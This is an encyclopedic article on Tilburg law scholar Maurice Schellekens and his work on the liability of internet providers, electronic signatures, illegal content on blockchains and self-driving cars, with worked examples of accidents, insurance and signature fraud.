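# Maurice Schellekens: a Tilburg law scholar on internet providers, electronic signatures and self-driving cars

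## His training and career, and the kinds of liability he writes about

Maurice Schellekens is a Dutch legal scholar at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), a department of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He has written about companies that carry other people's messages over the internet, electronic signatures and self-driving cars. When someone misuses a technology, or the technology fails, the victim may be a person defamed on a website, a company that trusted a forged signature or a cyclist whom a car did not detect. Much of Schellekens' work is about when the law should make someone else bear the victim's loss, and who that should be.

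### Career

Schellekens's profile at Tilburg University lists the titles "mr." (*meester in de rechten*), for a Dutch university degree in law, and "ir." (*ingenieur*), for a university degree in engineering. His writing reflects both kinds of training. He tends to explain how a technique works and where it fails before he turns to the legal rules.

The earliest entry on the profile is a research project that Schellekens carried out with D. van der Landen from 1993 to 1997. He took his doctorate on 23 March 2001 with the thesis *Aansprakelijkheid van Internetaanbieders* ("Liability of Internet Providers"), published in The Hague that year. It covers the legal position of companies that give access to the internet, or that store or pass on what others put there. His supervisors were Marc Groenhuijsen and Corien Prins. Prins stayed a close colleague, and two decades later they worked in the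 same research team.

Schellekens published *Electronic Signatures* in 2004, three years after his thesis, as the fifth volume of a series on information technology and law. He was then a senior researcher at Tilburg's Center for Law, Public Administration and Informatization, and the publisher also lists him under TILT. He began two further projects that year. One lasted until 2006, with Bert-Jaap Koops as principal investigator and Schellekens as co-investigator. The other was a larger collaboration that ran until the end of 2008.

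By 2015 he was a senior researcher at TILT. That year he published *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. The article grew out of RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project, and has 75 citations in the Scopus database, according to the university's record. Three later articles, from 2016, 2018 and 2022, deal with hacked cars, no-fault compensation schemes, and cars that fail to hand control back to a human in time.

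TILT's annual report for 2021 and 2022, TILT (2023), lists him as an assistant professor on 31 December 2022. He belonged to the Governance team, one of the department's three research teams. Its members treat governing technology as arbitrating between interests, often between people with conflicting worldviews. From 2019 to 2023 he took part in a department-wide project on regulating socio-technical change, with Inge Graef as principal investigator.

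Since 1 June 2025 Schellekens has sat on the societal advisory board of HDAB-NL, a programme that is building a "health data access body" for the Netherlands. The body will handle applications to reuse electronic health data for research, innovation and policy, and will give approved applicants access to the data in a secure environment, with patients' identities removed or masked. According to HDAB-NL (2024), the Dutch health ministry commissioned the programme, which started in December 2023. A European regulation requires every member state to designate such a body by March 2027 and to have it fully operating by March 2029, according to the law firm AKD's *European Health Data Space regulation* (2025). Health data is a new subject compared with cars and signatures, but it raises the same worry that people put a technology to a use with clear benefits, while those it may harm have not made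 the decision.

### TILT

The institute dates from 1994. Its researchers study how technology changes society and how the law should respond, and they come from law, philosophy, the social sciences, public administration and economics. In an undated description, FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, reported a staff of 25 researchers and listed electronic commerce and electronic government among the topics. By 2022 the department had grown to about 80 researchers from more than 25 countries, and its topics had expanded to include data protection, cybercrime, energy markets and artificial intelligence.

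In 2019 TILT merged with TILEC, another Tilburg research centre, to form a department called Law, Technology, Markets, and Society, according to citizenscience.eu's *Tilburg University*. The annual report for 2021 and 2022 still uses the name TILT throughout.

Liability is one of many topics at TILT, but it is included in the common research plan. The plan distinguishes between technology as something the law must deal with and technology as a tool governments can use to regulate. Under the first heading, TILT gives two examples of questions that new technology raises for lawyers: how to protect privacy under mass surveillance and how to adjust liability rules to self-driving cars.

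### What liability law is for

The legal terms in Schellekens' work are easiest to follow through a single accident. Suppose Anna lends her car to her brother Bram. At a junction, Bram turns right and hits Carla, who is cycling straight on. Carla breaks a leg, and her treatment and lost wages come to €40,000.

Without any rule, Carla would bear the €40,000 herself, since the accident happened to her. Schellekens describes liability law as determining whether the cost stays with the victim or passes to someone else, usually a person who helped cause the damage.

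Schellekens gives this body of law two functions. The first is to reduce the number and cost of accidents. Before an accident, people who may have to pay have a reason to take care, which he calls the incentive function. Afterwards, a court can correct someone who took too little care, which he calls the corrective function. The second is to compensate the victim, which matters most when the victim could not easily bear the loss alone. Carla, a private person with an injury, is the typical case.

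A rule can serve one of these functions and neglect the other. If the state paid Carla out of taxes and did nothing else, she would have her money, but neither Bram nor the car's maker would have a financial reason to prevent the next accident. Fining Bram would give him such a reason but leave Carla with nothing. Schellekens tries to serve both functions in his proposals for self-driving cars, which is why he does not simply recommend freeing manufacturers from liability.

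How much care can the law demand? Schellekens distinguishes two approaches. The first is utilitarian, and his example is a formula that goes back to the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is due if it costs less than the damage to be expected without it, and the expected damage is the probability of the accident multiplied by its amount:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. Suppose a blind-spot camera costs €150 and would certainly prevent accidents like Carla's, and that without it the chance of one over the life of the car is 1 in 100. The expected damage is then €400, which is more than the camera costs, so the car should have one. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage falls to €40 and the formula no longer requires the camera.

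The second approach starts from duties. Bram had to give way to a cyclist going straight on, whether or not a calculation would have favoured it. The difference between the approaches is small in an ordinary collision, but it grows when a manufacturer can show that its machine causes less harm in total, even though the machine has hurt the person in front of the court.

### The driver, the holder and the producer

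Carla may have a claim against Bram, who drove; Anna, who keeps the car; and the company that made it. What she has to show varies by party and by country.

Under *fault-based* liability, a driver pays only if he did something wrong, such as turning without looking. British law applies this rule to drivers. German law presumes that the driver was at fault, so he must prove otherwise to avoid liability. France has *risk-based* liability, under which a driver may have to pay even if he drove faultlessly. Schellekens writes that a legislator may find this reasonable because whoever drives a car brings a risk into society, and because drivers have to carry insurance anyway.

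Anna was at home when the accident happened, but many legal systems also give Carla a claim against her. This is *holder liability*, the liability of the person who keeps the registered vehicle. Anna may have been at fault herself, for instance if she gave Bram the keys when he was plainly unfit to drive, but in Germany she is liable even if she wasn't. German holder liability, called *Halterhaftung*, requires only that the operation of the car caused death, injury or damage to property. The reasoning is again that she put a source of danger on the road and should pay for the harm it causes.

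Dutch law reaches nearly the same result in a different way. The owner or holder is liable to people outside the vehicle unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, roughly an outside event for which nobody on the side of the car is responsible. This defence is so hard to establish that Schellekens regards the rule as formally a kind of fault liability but close to risk liability in practice. The rule has a large gap, because it is meant to protect weaker road users and does not cover damage to other motor vehicles or to the people and goods inside them. Carla can rely on it because she was on a bicycle. If she had been in another car, she would have to rely on Bram's fault or on a claim against the manufacturer.

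If the car was instead driving itself through the junction, as its maker had said it could, while Bram was reading, it is hard to say what he did wrong. A claim that depends on the driver's fault is of little use here, and Schellekens expects driver liability to become less suitable as the human role shrinks. Anna's position is the same as before. Holder liability has the practical advantage that nobody needs to find out whether a person or a machine was in control.

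The manufacturer may also be liable. *Product liability* is a producer's duty to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, and EU law has largely harmonised it. Carla need not prove that anyone at the factory was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective. Under the European directive of 1985, on which Schellekens relied in 2015, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. All circumstances count, including how the producer presented the product, how it could reasonably be expected to be used, and when it came on the market.

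The test is objective, so it does not depend on what Carla or Anna privately hoped for. It also does not demand perfect safety. Schellekens points out that a good luxury car needs about 35 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour. A shorter braking distance would probably prevent some accidents, but it would be unreasonable to call the car unsafe for that reason. People know from experience what to expect of brakes, but they have no such experience with self-driving cars. A court therefore has to base the standard on something else, and a manufacturer cannot be sure in advance what that will be.

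The producer can also avoid paying by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Product liability is therefore a more laborious route for Carla than a claim against Anna, even though she does not have to prove that the producer was to blame.

In his 2015 article, Schellekens analyses the 1985 directive on product liability, which is being replaced. In 2025 the Netherlands was preparing to write the new EU directive into its own law, according to the economic policy think tank ECIPE (2025).

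### Who pays in the end

Most European countries require the driver or holder of a car to insure it, because a claim for €40,000 is of little use against someone who has no money. In practice, Carla will therefore deal with an insurance company.

The common type is *third-party insurance*, in which Anna's insurer pays what she owes to someone else. The claim still depends on liability, so if Anna owes Carla nothing, neither does the insurer. If Anna is illegally uninsured, Carla can turn to a fund for such cases. If Anna had been driving alone and had broken her leg hitting a tree, her liability insurance would not have paid for the injury, and she would have had nobody to hold liable except, perhaps, the manufacturer.

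*First-party insurance* covers the damage itself, whoever is liable. In the simplest case, Anna buys a policy for her own injuries and claims on it after hitting the tree. Many drivers have no such policy because it is generally voluntary. Sweden has made this kind of insurance compulsory and based its whole system for traffic accidents on it. There, Bram would claim for any injury on the insurance of the car he was in, and Carla, who was not in a car, would claim on the insurance of the car that hit her. The label "first-party" is slightly odd in her case because she did not buy the policy, but the insurer pays for her injury without first establishing that Anna or Bram owes her anything. Swedish victims may still sue the person responsible, but they hardly ever do because claiming on the insurance is so much easier.

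If Anna's insurer pays Carla her €40,000 and an investigation then finds an error in the software that steered the car, the insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This is *recourse*, a claim against the party responsible for the damage by an insurer that has paid the victim. It separates the two functions of liability law in time, because Carla gets her compensation before the two companies settle their dispute over the software.

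How much manufacturers pay then depends on how freely insurers can use this right. If insurers have no recourse, the producer of a dangerous car pays nothing when it injures someone, and Schellekens concludes that liability law gives producers no incentive to build safer cars. If insurers pursue every claim, the manufacturer pays about as much as before, but to insurers instead of victims. Schellekens wants insurers to keep some recourse, and he hopes they will use it more against makers of substandard cars than against careful makers who have had bad luck.

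## Internet providers, electronic signatures and online content

### When a provider is liable for what others post

Schellekens wrote his doctoral thesis, *Aansprakelijkheid van Internetaanbieders*, while the law on internet providers' liability was changing. In June 2000 the European Union adopted a directive on electronic commerce that exempts providers from liability under certain conditions. He received his doctorate nine months later, and the Netherlands did not put the directive into national law until 2004. Until then, Dutch judges had to apply general rules that did not mention internet providers.

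The Dutch minister of justice set out the general rules in a paper for parliament, *Notitie over de aansprakelijkheid van tussenpersonen op het Internet* (Korthals, 1999). It started from the principle that what holds offline also holds online. Whoever puts unlawful material on the internet is liable for it, while a provider is liable only for its own wrongful act or omission. Dutch law had no equivalent, for providers, of the rule that makes the holder of a car liable when someone else drives it and hits a cyclist.

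If a customer of a hosting company posts a pirated textbook, a publisher suing the company in civil law has to show that the company itself was careless. Korthals gives four factors that determine how much care a court can expect. Three are the terms of the Learned Hand formula: the size of the damage, its probability and the burden of preventing it. The fourth is the nature and social usefulness of the activity, which favours providers because the public depends on them for information.

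Knowledge matters just as much, because a provider is careless only if it knew, or should have understood, that its conduct could cause damage. A company that stores or passes on data automatically therefore faced little risk of liability, and in 1999 it often had no practical way to intervene anyway. The risk is greater if the customer has infringed copyright before and the publisher supplies concrete evidence that he is doing it again.

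Korthals thought that a provider should have to remove material after a complaint only if nobody could reasonably doubt that the material was unlawful. Otherwise anyone could silence a website by complaining to its host. A court in The Hague had reached a similar result in June 1999, when the Church of Scientology sued the provider XS4ALL and others over copyright. It held that a provider acts unlawfully if it does nothing after a notice whose correctness it cannot reasonably doubt.

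Korthals reached nearly the same conclusion under criminal law. A provider would usually be prosecuted as an accomplice, which requires that it helped on purpose. A company that only supplies the connection, knows nothing of the content and has no real power to intervene cannot be guilty. A provider is to blame if it has clear indications of an offence on its computers, such as repeated reports from customers or a signal from the police, and fails to act at once. Korthals found no general duty in either branch of the law to check material in advance. In criminal law, he wrote, such a duty would amount to forced self-censorship.

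The directive replaced part of this case-by-case weighing with fixed categories. A company that only transmits data or provides network access has practically no liability for the content. One that makes temporary copies to speed up traffic must meet a few more conditions. A hosting company, which stores data at a customer's request, is exempt if it does not know of illegal content or removes it promptly once it does. Member states may not impose a general duty to monitor.

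Korthals had objected to the first category when it was still a draft, because a transmitter could know that material was illegal, be able to stop it, and still owe the victim no damages. He expected such cases to be rare, and the victim could still ask a court for an injunction. The Dutch approach would have held that transmitter liable, but it would also have left every other provider less certain about its own liability.

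Schellekens returned to the subject as one of fifteen contributors to a survey of internet regulation in eight countries, the volume that includes van Eechoud and van Daalen's *Handhaving van intellectuele eigendomsrechten* (2002). According to its chapter on providers, full liability would soon reduce the supply of internet services, while full exemption would hamper enforcement, because the original source can often be traced through the provider. The chapter also points to a gap in the European directive, which covered all kinds of unlawful content but had no procedure for *notice and takedown*, in which a rightsholder notifies the provider and the provider removes the material. American copyright law had such a procedure by statute.

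The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, now governs providers throughout the EU. It keeps the exemptions and the ban on general monitoring. It also requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content electronically and to give the affected customer reasons when they remove something.

### What a signature does

In the 2004 book *Electronic Signatures*, Schellekens returns to the slogan about offline and online law and treats it as a catch-phrase that saves lawyers no work. The law had long given legal effect to paper signatures. A 1999 European directive extended that effect to electronic signatures that met certain requirements. It relied on *functional equivalence*, the idea that a new technique deserves the same legal status as an old one if it performs the same functions. Schellekens studied the literature and interviewed experts to find out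 how far electronic techniques perform the functions of a paper signature.

A handwritten signature shows who signed and that the signer approved the text. It is on the same sheet as the text, so a later change may leave traces. Picking up a pen also gives people a moment to think. In *What is a Signature?*, a paper on English law, Chris Reed lists validating official acts as a subsidiary function of a signature.

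A password or PIN identifies the signer fairly well as long as it stays secret, but it is not linked to the text. If a customer logs in to a shop and orders ten cases of wine, the password does not prevent anyone from changing the ten to a hundred in the shop's records.

Biometric techniques measure the body or its movements. A tablet, for instance, can record the speed and pressure of a pen, which are hard for another person to imitate. But a computer can copy the recording, and without some further technique, the copy can be attached to any document. A person can also replace a leaked password, but not a fingerprint.

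In *symmetric encryption*, the sender and recipient share one secret key. If someone without the key alters a message, it will fail the recipient's check. This is enough for two parties who trust each other. It is much less useful in a dispute, because the recipient has the same key and could have written the message himself.

A *digital signature* removes this problem by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for signing, and everybody else can check the result with a public key. In RSA, a widely used system, software first reduces the message to a number *h*, called its hash. It then computes the signature *s* from the private number *d*, and the recipient checks it with the public numbers *e* and *n*:

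$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad\qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

"Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. If *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the message's hash is 5, the signature is 14, because 5⁷ = 78,125 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. The recipient calculates 14³ = 2,744 and finds a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone changes the order and the hash becomes 6, the check fails. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which is meant to keep outsiders from working out *d*.

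The calculation links a message to a key. To link the key to a person, the recipient needs a *certificate*, a third party's statement that the public key belongs to that person. The digital signature comes closest to a handwritten one in what it can prove about the text, but it depends on a company that the recipient may never have heard of. Clicking a button also may not make the signer stop and think the way taking out a pen does.

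### An order signed with a stolen key

Suppose Noor runs a restaurant and keeps her private key on a smartcard. A thief takes the card, learns the PIN and orders €8,000 of wine from a merchant for delivery to a rented garage. The merchant checks the signature and the certificate, finds both in order and sends the wine. When he asks Noor for payment, she says she never ordered anything.

The merchant can prove that someone used Noor's key and that nobody has changed the order since, but not that Noor herself used the key. If this were a paper order and she firmly denied her signature, Dutch civil procedure would require the merchant to prove that it was hers, and he could bring in a handwriting expert. A digital signature has no handwriting to examine, and it is equally valid whoever enters the PIN.

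When neither side can show who held the card, the outcome therefore depends on the burden of proof. If the court presumes from a valid signature that the key's owner used it, Noor has to make the theft plausible, perhaps with a police report and evidence about the garage. If the court presumes nothing, the merchant will probably lose, even against a customer who did order the wine and now regrets it.

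If the court accepts that a thief placed the order, the merchant normally bears the €8,000 loss unless he finds the thief. He has a better case against Noor if she wrote the PIN on the card or waited a week before reporting it missing, since he can then argue that her carelessness led him to rely on the signature. The certificate company may also have to pay. Suppose Noor reported the theft on Monday, the thief ordered on Wednesday, and the company did not revoke her certificate until Thursday. Under the 1999 directive, a company that had issued a "qualified" certificate, the kind subject to the strictest requirements, was liable to a merchant who reasonably relied on it, unless it could prove that it had not been negligent.

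Noor and the merchant can agree that the law recognises digital signatures and still disagree about everything else. This is a good reason to share Schellekens' view that it is "naïve" at best to think that the European rules on valid signatures had solved a core problem of electronic commerce. Under the directive, a court could not refuse to admit a signature as evidence merely because it was electronic. But courts still had to decide how much the signature proved, and businesses still had to decide whether the technique was worth the trouble. This is why his book also discusses alternatives to electronic signatures, misuse and the burden of proof.

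He devotes a separate chapter to privacy, which is easy to overlook when comparing electronic signatures with paper ones. A certificate with Noor's name on it is personal data, and she sends it with every order she signs. If she uses the same key with her bank, her doctor and her wine merchant, anyone who obtains their records can link them. Biometric signatures raise a different worry, because the company that checks them needs a stored sample of the customer's characteristics for comparison.

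The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 replaced the directive in July 2016. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments did not have to write it into their own laws, as the signature company ZealiD notes. eIDAS kept the directive's three levels: electronic signatures of any kind, "advanced" ones that are linked to the signer and reveal later changes, and "qualified" ones, which have the same legal effect as handwritten signatures. The rules are formally neutral between techniques, but in practice, according to *eIDAS and E-Signature*, a guide from the vendor eSignLive, the requirements for qualified certificates suggest that only digital certificate technology is suitable.

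A 2024 amendment requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that lets people identify themselves and make qualified signatures, free of charge for private use. The wallet should make strong signatures much more common. Courts will still have to decide the legal consequences when someone other than the owner gets hold of the means of signing.

### Who may order a takedown

When the Netherlands implemented the directive on electronic commerce, it added Article 54a to its Criminal Code. Under this article, a provider escapes prosecution for other people's data if it obeys a public prosecutor's order to make the data inaccessible. It was unclear whether the article also gave the prosecutor the power to issue such an order.

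Schellekens examined this with Bert-Jaap Koops and W.G. Teepe in the 2008 Cycris report *Wat niet weg is, is gezien* (roughly, "what isn't gone has been seen"). They concluded that Article 54a was not a sufficient legal basis. Their main objection was that the procedure did too little to protect internet users and the freedom of information. A provider that gains immunity by obeying an order to remove a user's page has little reason to defend that user's right to speak, so someone else has to check whether the prosecutor is right.

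The minister of justice accepted the findings and announced that the law would change. In two cases, in 2008 and 2009, judges refused prosecutors permission for an order under the article. The government later proposed a new power that prosecutors could use without a judge's prior approval. In a public consultation, Marnix de Bil objected that the Tilburg researchers had expressly advised keeping this check. The Computer Crime Act III, in force since March 2019, requires prosecutors to get a judge's authorisation first.

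*Are internet robots adequately regulated?* (Schellekens, 2013) discusses the rules for internet robots, programs that automatically visit websites and copy their contents. Unlike a provider that handles material others put online, a robot's operator does the copying itself. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask robots to stay away from certain pages, but a robot can ignore the request, and legal scholars disagree about whether its operator is then liable.

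### Illegal content on a blockchain

Notice and takedown works only if the provider can delete content. *Does regulation of illegal content in the EU need reconsideration* (Schellekens, 2019) considers blockchains, whose supporters advertise that nobody can delete data from them. A *blockchain* is a database of which many people keep a full copy. New data are added in blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous one. Bitcoin users can attach arbitrary data to a payment, and some have stored illegal content this way. Schellekens limits himself to material that only deletion or blocking can remedy, such as pirated works, images of child abuse and terrorist content.

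He first asks whether the administrators of *full nodes*, who maintain full copies, can use the exemption for hosting companies, and thinks they probably can. They store what users upload, often for a fee or the chance of one, and their software processes it automatically, so they normally neither know nor control what it contains. To keep the exemption, an administrator who receives a notice about illegal content must, like any host, act promptly to remove it or block access.

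The administrator can delete the data from his computer, but the altered block then no longer matches the hash in the next one. Other participants will ignore his broken chain, he can no longer earn anything from it, and the content is still available from everybody else. Schellekens concludes that the administrator is very unlikely to comply.

Administrators can change a blockchain if enough of them act together. This happened on Ethereum after a participant exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on that blockchain, and diverted a large part of its money. Administrators with more than half of the network's processing power rebuilt the chain from that point and left the diversion out. Schellekens does not think they would go to such expense and find a majority every time a notice arrives. Computer scientists have designed blockchains that permit deletion, but in 2019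 nobody had experience with them outside the laboratory.

Some computer scientists proposed keeping illegal content out. One method is to filter new data. Another is to charge more for long transactions, because people hide pictures in the space meant for a list of recipients, and most Bitcoin payments have no more than two. Schellekens assesses both measures using a framework from an EU Court of Justice judgment on internet filtering, which balances the rights of victims against those of users and providers. A filter often cannot tell whether an uploader has a licence, so it will miss some illegal material. An administrator who fears liability will also block lawful material without court review. Higher prices make speech more expensive and still let through illegal content from uploaders willing to pay.

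Schellekens asks why anyone needs a database that nobody can alter. The usual answer is that it removes the need to trust a bank or a business partner. He replies that trust is often sensible, because a quick look at someone's reputation removes much of the risk, and eliminating the rest is not worth the effort. Blockchain users also have to trust the code. They could inspect it themselves, but the investors in The DAO evidently had not, and anyone who hires an expert to do it has to trust the expert.

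If complete immutability is less valuable than its supporters claim, there is less reason to change the law to accommodate it. Schellekens therefore recommends keeping the existing rules and expects developers to adapt, for instance by building blockchains with a gatekeeper or a way to send one notice to many nodes. He regards immutability as a matter of degree and wants developers to work out how much of it each application needs.

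The argument is persuasive for blockchains that companies or groups of banks have yet to build, because the builders will want to operate legally and can choose a suitable design. It is weaker for Bitcoin, whose participants are spread around the world and have a financial interest in leaving old blocks unchanged. Schellekens admits that under present conditions the people who send notices "draw the short stick". Keeping the law as it is may influence future blockchains, but it gives notice senders no way to remove what is already in Bitcoin's.

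## Why liability could delay self-driving cars, and how insurance could help

Schellekens developed his argument about self-driving cars in RoboLaw, a research project on the law and ethics of robots. According to its *Project Description*, RoboLaw began in March 2012 with almost €1.5 million from the EU. Erica Palmerini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa coordinated it. The researchers studied automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. TILT studied the cars, and its legal question was whether liability law, especially product liability, delays their introduction. The researchers concluded in the project's *Final Report Summary* that such a *chilling effect* was "a distinct possibility".

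Schellekens sets out the full argument in his 2015 article, using degrees of automation defined by a German expert group. With *partial* automation, the car controls its speed and steering, but the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. With *high* automation, the driver can do something else, because the system detects its own limits and alerts the driver to take over well in advance. With *full* automation, the car also brings itself to safety if the driver does not respond, for instance by parking on the hard shoulder. The article is mainly about high and full automation.

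### What a court could expect of the car

When a self-driving car crashes, the cause is more likely to lie in the control system than in the user's actions, so the victim has more reason to sue the manufacturer. Schellekens thinks even partial automation raises the manufacturer's risk somewhat. Supervising a machine is passive, so people get distracted, and a court may hold that the manufacturer should have designed the car with this in mind.

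People have no experience with automated cars, so Schellekens works out how safe they may expect one to be by comparing it with a human-driven car, which does the same job on the same roads. Since society will not want to become less safe, people may expect an automated car to be at least as safe as a human-driven one.

This is still vague. Automated cars do not get drunk or tired, but their sensors can fail in ways that eyes do not, and human drivers differ greatly from each other. Schellekens distinguishes three more precise readings:

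- **The statistical standard:** automated cars cause fewer and less severe accidents than human drivers do on average.
- **The best-driver standard:** when an automated car has an accident, even the best human driver could not have avoided it.
- **The single-accident standard:** the court asks whether an average or good human driver would have avoided the accident before it.

Schellekens argues that it is rational for society to admit automated cars once they meet the statistical standard, because accidents will then fall. But only large-scale use can produce the statistics to prove that the cars meet it, and a judge has to decide about one collision and one injured person. He expects that courts may prefer the single-accident standard because it is easier to apply. That standard is also appealing because it is hard to defend a car that did worse than a good driver would have.

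Koopman's team has since recommended a similar test, quoted in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). There would be no liability for an automated car's performance if the car reduced risk as a hypothetical "reasonable human driver" would. The test is fair to a victim whom an attentive driver would not have harmed. It is demanding for the manufacturer, because a machine can avoid many human errors and still make a few that no competent human would.

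Marketing adds to the problem, because advertising a car as a place to work or relax raises the level of safety that people may expect. The company can attach a disclaimer, but Schellekens doubts that this will help much. In the *Jetblast* case of 2004, which concerned an airport manager's liability, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the test for a warning is whether it can be expected to make people avoid the danger. Legal scholars think the same reasoning applies to products. A notice telling passengers to watch the road at all times would therefore do little to protect the manufacturer from liability, since people buy the car so that they don't have to watch the road.

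### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause 100 serious accidents per billion kilometres and automated cars cause 60, of which a good driver would have avoided 20. The automated cars meet the statistical standard. They fail the single-accident standard in 20 cases, and they also fail the best-driver standard, since the best driver would have avoided at least those 20. The manufacturer could lose 20 lawsuits per billion kilometres. Telling the court that there were 40 fewer accidents overall would not help much, because nobody can identify the people who were spared.

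The manufacturer decides to wait a year, in which its cars would have driven 10 billion kilometres. People drive that distance themselves and cause 1,000 serious accidents. The automated cars would have caused 600, so the delay leads to 400 more serious accidents.

The manufacturer may reply that it spent the year making the car safer. If it eliminated all 20 avoidable accidents per billion kilometres, the later car would cause only 40, or 400 a year. That is 200 fewer a year than a car that stayed at 60, so after two years on the road it would make up for the 400 extra accidents caused by the delay. But a company that can correct its software after the sale can release the car early and still improve it. If it would have made the same improvements at the same speed anyway, the delay causes 400 extra accidents with no safety benefit.

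Schellekens describes a chilling effect in which manufacturers, fearing liability and bad publicity, hold back cars that are already safer on average. He assumes that everything else stays the same, though competition between manufacturers could bring the launch forward and motorists' unease in automated cars could delay it.

### Insurance between the victim and the manufacturer

Schellekens' first condition for a remedy is that liability law must keep both its functions, compensation and prevention. Victims who are unsure of compensation would fight harder for it in court, making manufacturers even more cautious. Prevention matters because regulators could not yet specify what an automated car must be able to do. In 2015, for instance, the British government chose a code of practice for road tests because certification rules would have taken too long to write. The American scholars Mitchell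 Polinsky and Steven Shavell had argued that market forces can make product liability unnecessary. Schellekens replies that this holds only where safety regulation is strong.

His other condition is that the solution must apply throughout the EU. Member states already have to admit vehicles that another member state has approved, but their traffic rules and road layouts differ. He wants to prevent disputes about whether a car that may drive itself in one country may also do so in another.

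He also assumes that automated cars will enter the market only when they are statistically safer than human drivers, and that motor insurers want fewer and less severe accidents. He considers the first assumption reasonable partly because manufacturers would remain liable, so it depends on the remedy preserving some of the liability pressure that causes the delay. The second is plausible if competition prevents insurers from raising premiums, since they then earn more by paying out less. Where competition is weak, more damage can mean higher premiums, turnover and profit. Schellekens leaves this question to empirical research but sees no reason to be "overly pessimistic".

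If both assumptions hold, insurers should be willing to cover automated cars. They might hesitate without accident data, which nobody can collect until someone insures the cars. Schellekens expects this problem to be small because manufacturers introduce automation one feature at a time.

The table shows whose injuries compulsory motor insurance would cover if a car crashed while driving itself, under the national rules that Schellekens compared.

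| Scheme | A cyclist it hits | The driver of another car it hits | Its owner, injured inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's fault (Britain, 2015) | Only if its driver was at fault | Only if its driver was at fault | No |
| Holder liability (Germany) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holder liability (Netherlands) | Yes, except in rare cases of force majeure | No | No |
| First-party traffic insurance (Sweden) | Yes | Yes, through the insurance of the driver's own car | Yes |

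Driver liability is the least suited of these schemes to automated cars. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas note in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability* that Britain has since adopted the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act (2018), which focuses on insurance.

One advantage of holder liability is that it already exists in Germany and many other countries. But where the answer in the table is "no", an injured person without other insurance may turn to the manufacturer, and the chilling effect returns. A manufacturer would also face more claims in the Netherlands than in Germany for the same car. Schellekens therefore wants some harmonisation. For owners injured in their own cars, he would either leave the remaining risk with manufacturers, since it may be too small to affect innovation, or make additional insurance compulsory.

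The Swedish scheme has no such gaps, and it spends less on establishing who was liable, so more of the money reaches victims. Schellekens therefore wants other countries to consider it seriously, even apart from automated cars. He suggests they could require Swedish-style insurance for automated cars while keeping their existing liability law.

He admits that this could be expensive. Making claims easier may lead to more of them. Sweden's generous social insurance also pays many accident costs and cannot recover them from motor insurers, so premiums would have to cover more in a country with less social insurance. Buyers might then pay more to insure an automated car than an ordinary one, even though the plan assumes that the automated car is safer. The Swedish scheme also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, although higher premiums for accident-prone vehicles restore some of it.

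Under either type of insurance, insurers would keep the right to recover their payouts from manufacturers, so that the makers of dangerous cars still pay. Schellekens' hope that insurers will spare careful manufacturers is the weakest part of the plan. An insurer that drops a €40,000 claim bears the whole loss, while all its competitors share the benefit of safer roads. Competition is supposed to make insurers want fewer accidents, but it also gives each of them a reason to recover whatever it can. Schellekens concedes that some insurers may sue opportunistically, and he presents the plan as a way to contain the problem, with no guarantee. The plan is more likely to take some of the emotion out of the dispute, since the manufacturer would face an insurance company in court instead of an injured cyclist.

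### Has liability delayed anything?

Schellekens infers the possible delay from manufacturers' incentives rather than measuring it. For the claim that manufacturers wait for a stricter standard, he cites his own unpublished report of a RoboLaw meeting in Munich on 29 October 2013. According to the same report, however, a representative of a major car manufacturer said the company would assume complete liability when necessary, which is some reason for doubt. Schellekens also notes that not everyone in Europe believes the risk of a chilling effect is large.

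Volvo, Mercedes and Google have since accepted liability, according to *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars*, an undated Robohub blog post. Its author still thinks that makers of self-driving cars have more reason to fear liability. Accepting liability can still lead to delay, because a company that has promised to pay for every accident may wait to release its cars until it expects very few.

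De Bruyne and Werbrouck took up the argument in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law* (2018), in the journal that had published it. They warn that technical rules and test programmes may be partly in vain without suitable liability law. They also cite earlier work by De Bruyne and a colleague, who feared that the European test of expected safety comes close to demanding absolute safety. This supports the claim that manufacturers have reason to fear liability, but it does not show that any of them delayed a launch.

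There is better evidence for the effect of bad publicity. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Later a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Jonathan Adkins, head of an American association of road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. These episodes fit Schellekens' account, but they do not show how much the fear of lawsuits mattered, as opposed to the fear of bad publicity or regulators.

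The launch dates also do not show whether liability delayed self-driving cars. Most forecasts that Schellekens cited in 2015 put automated cars on the market between 2020 and 2025. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but nobody knows whether it would have started earlier under different liability rules. Waymo also runs its own fleet, so its experience is weak evidence of how liability affects a manufacturer that sells cars to private owners.

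### The case for making manufacturers pay

Lohmann (2016), in *Liability Issues Concerning Self-Driving Vehicles*, accepts that manufacturers will face more claims and that this could discourage innovation, but thinks they should bear the risk. The manufacturer designs the car, tests it and instructs its users, so it can do the most to prevent accidents. It also profits from selling automated cars and can pass some of the cost on to buyers.

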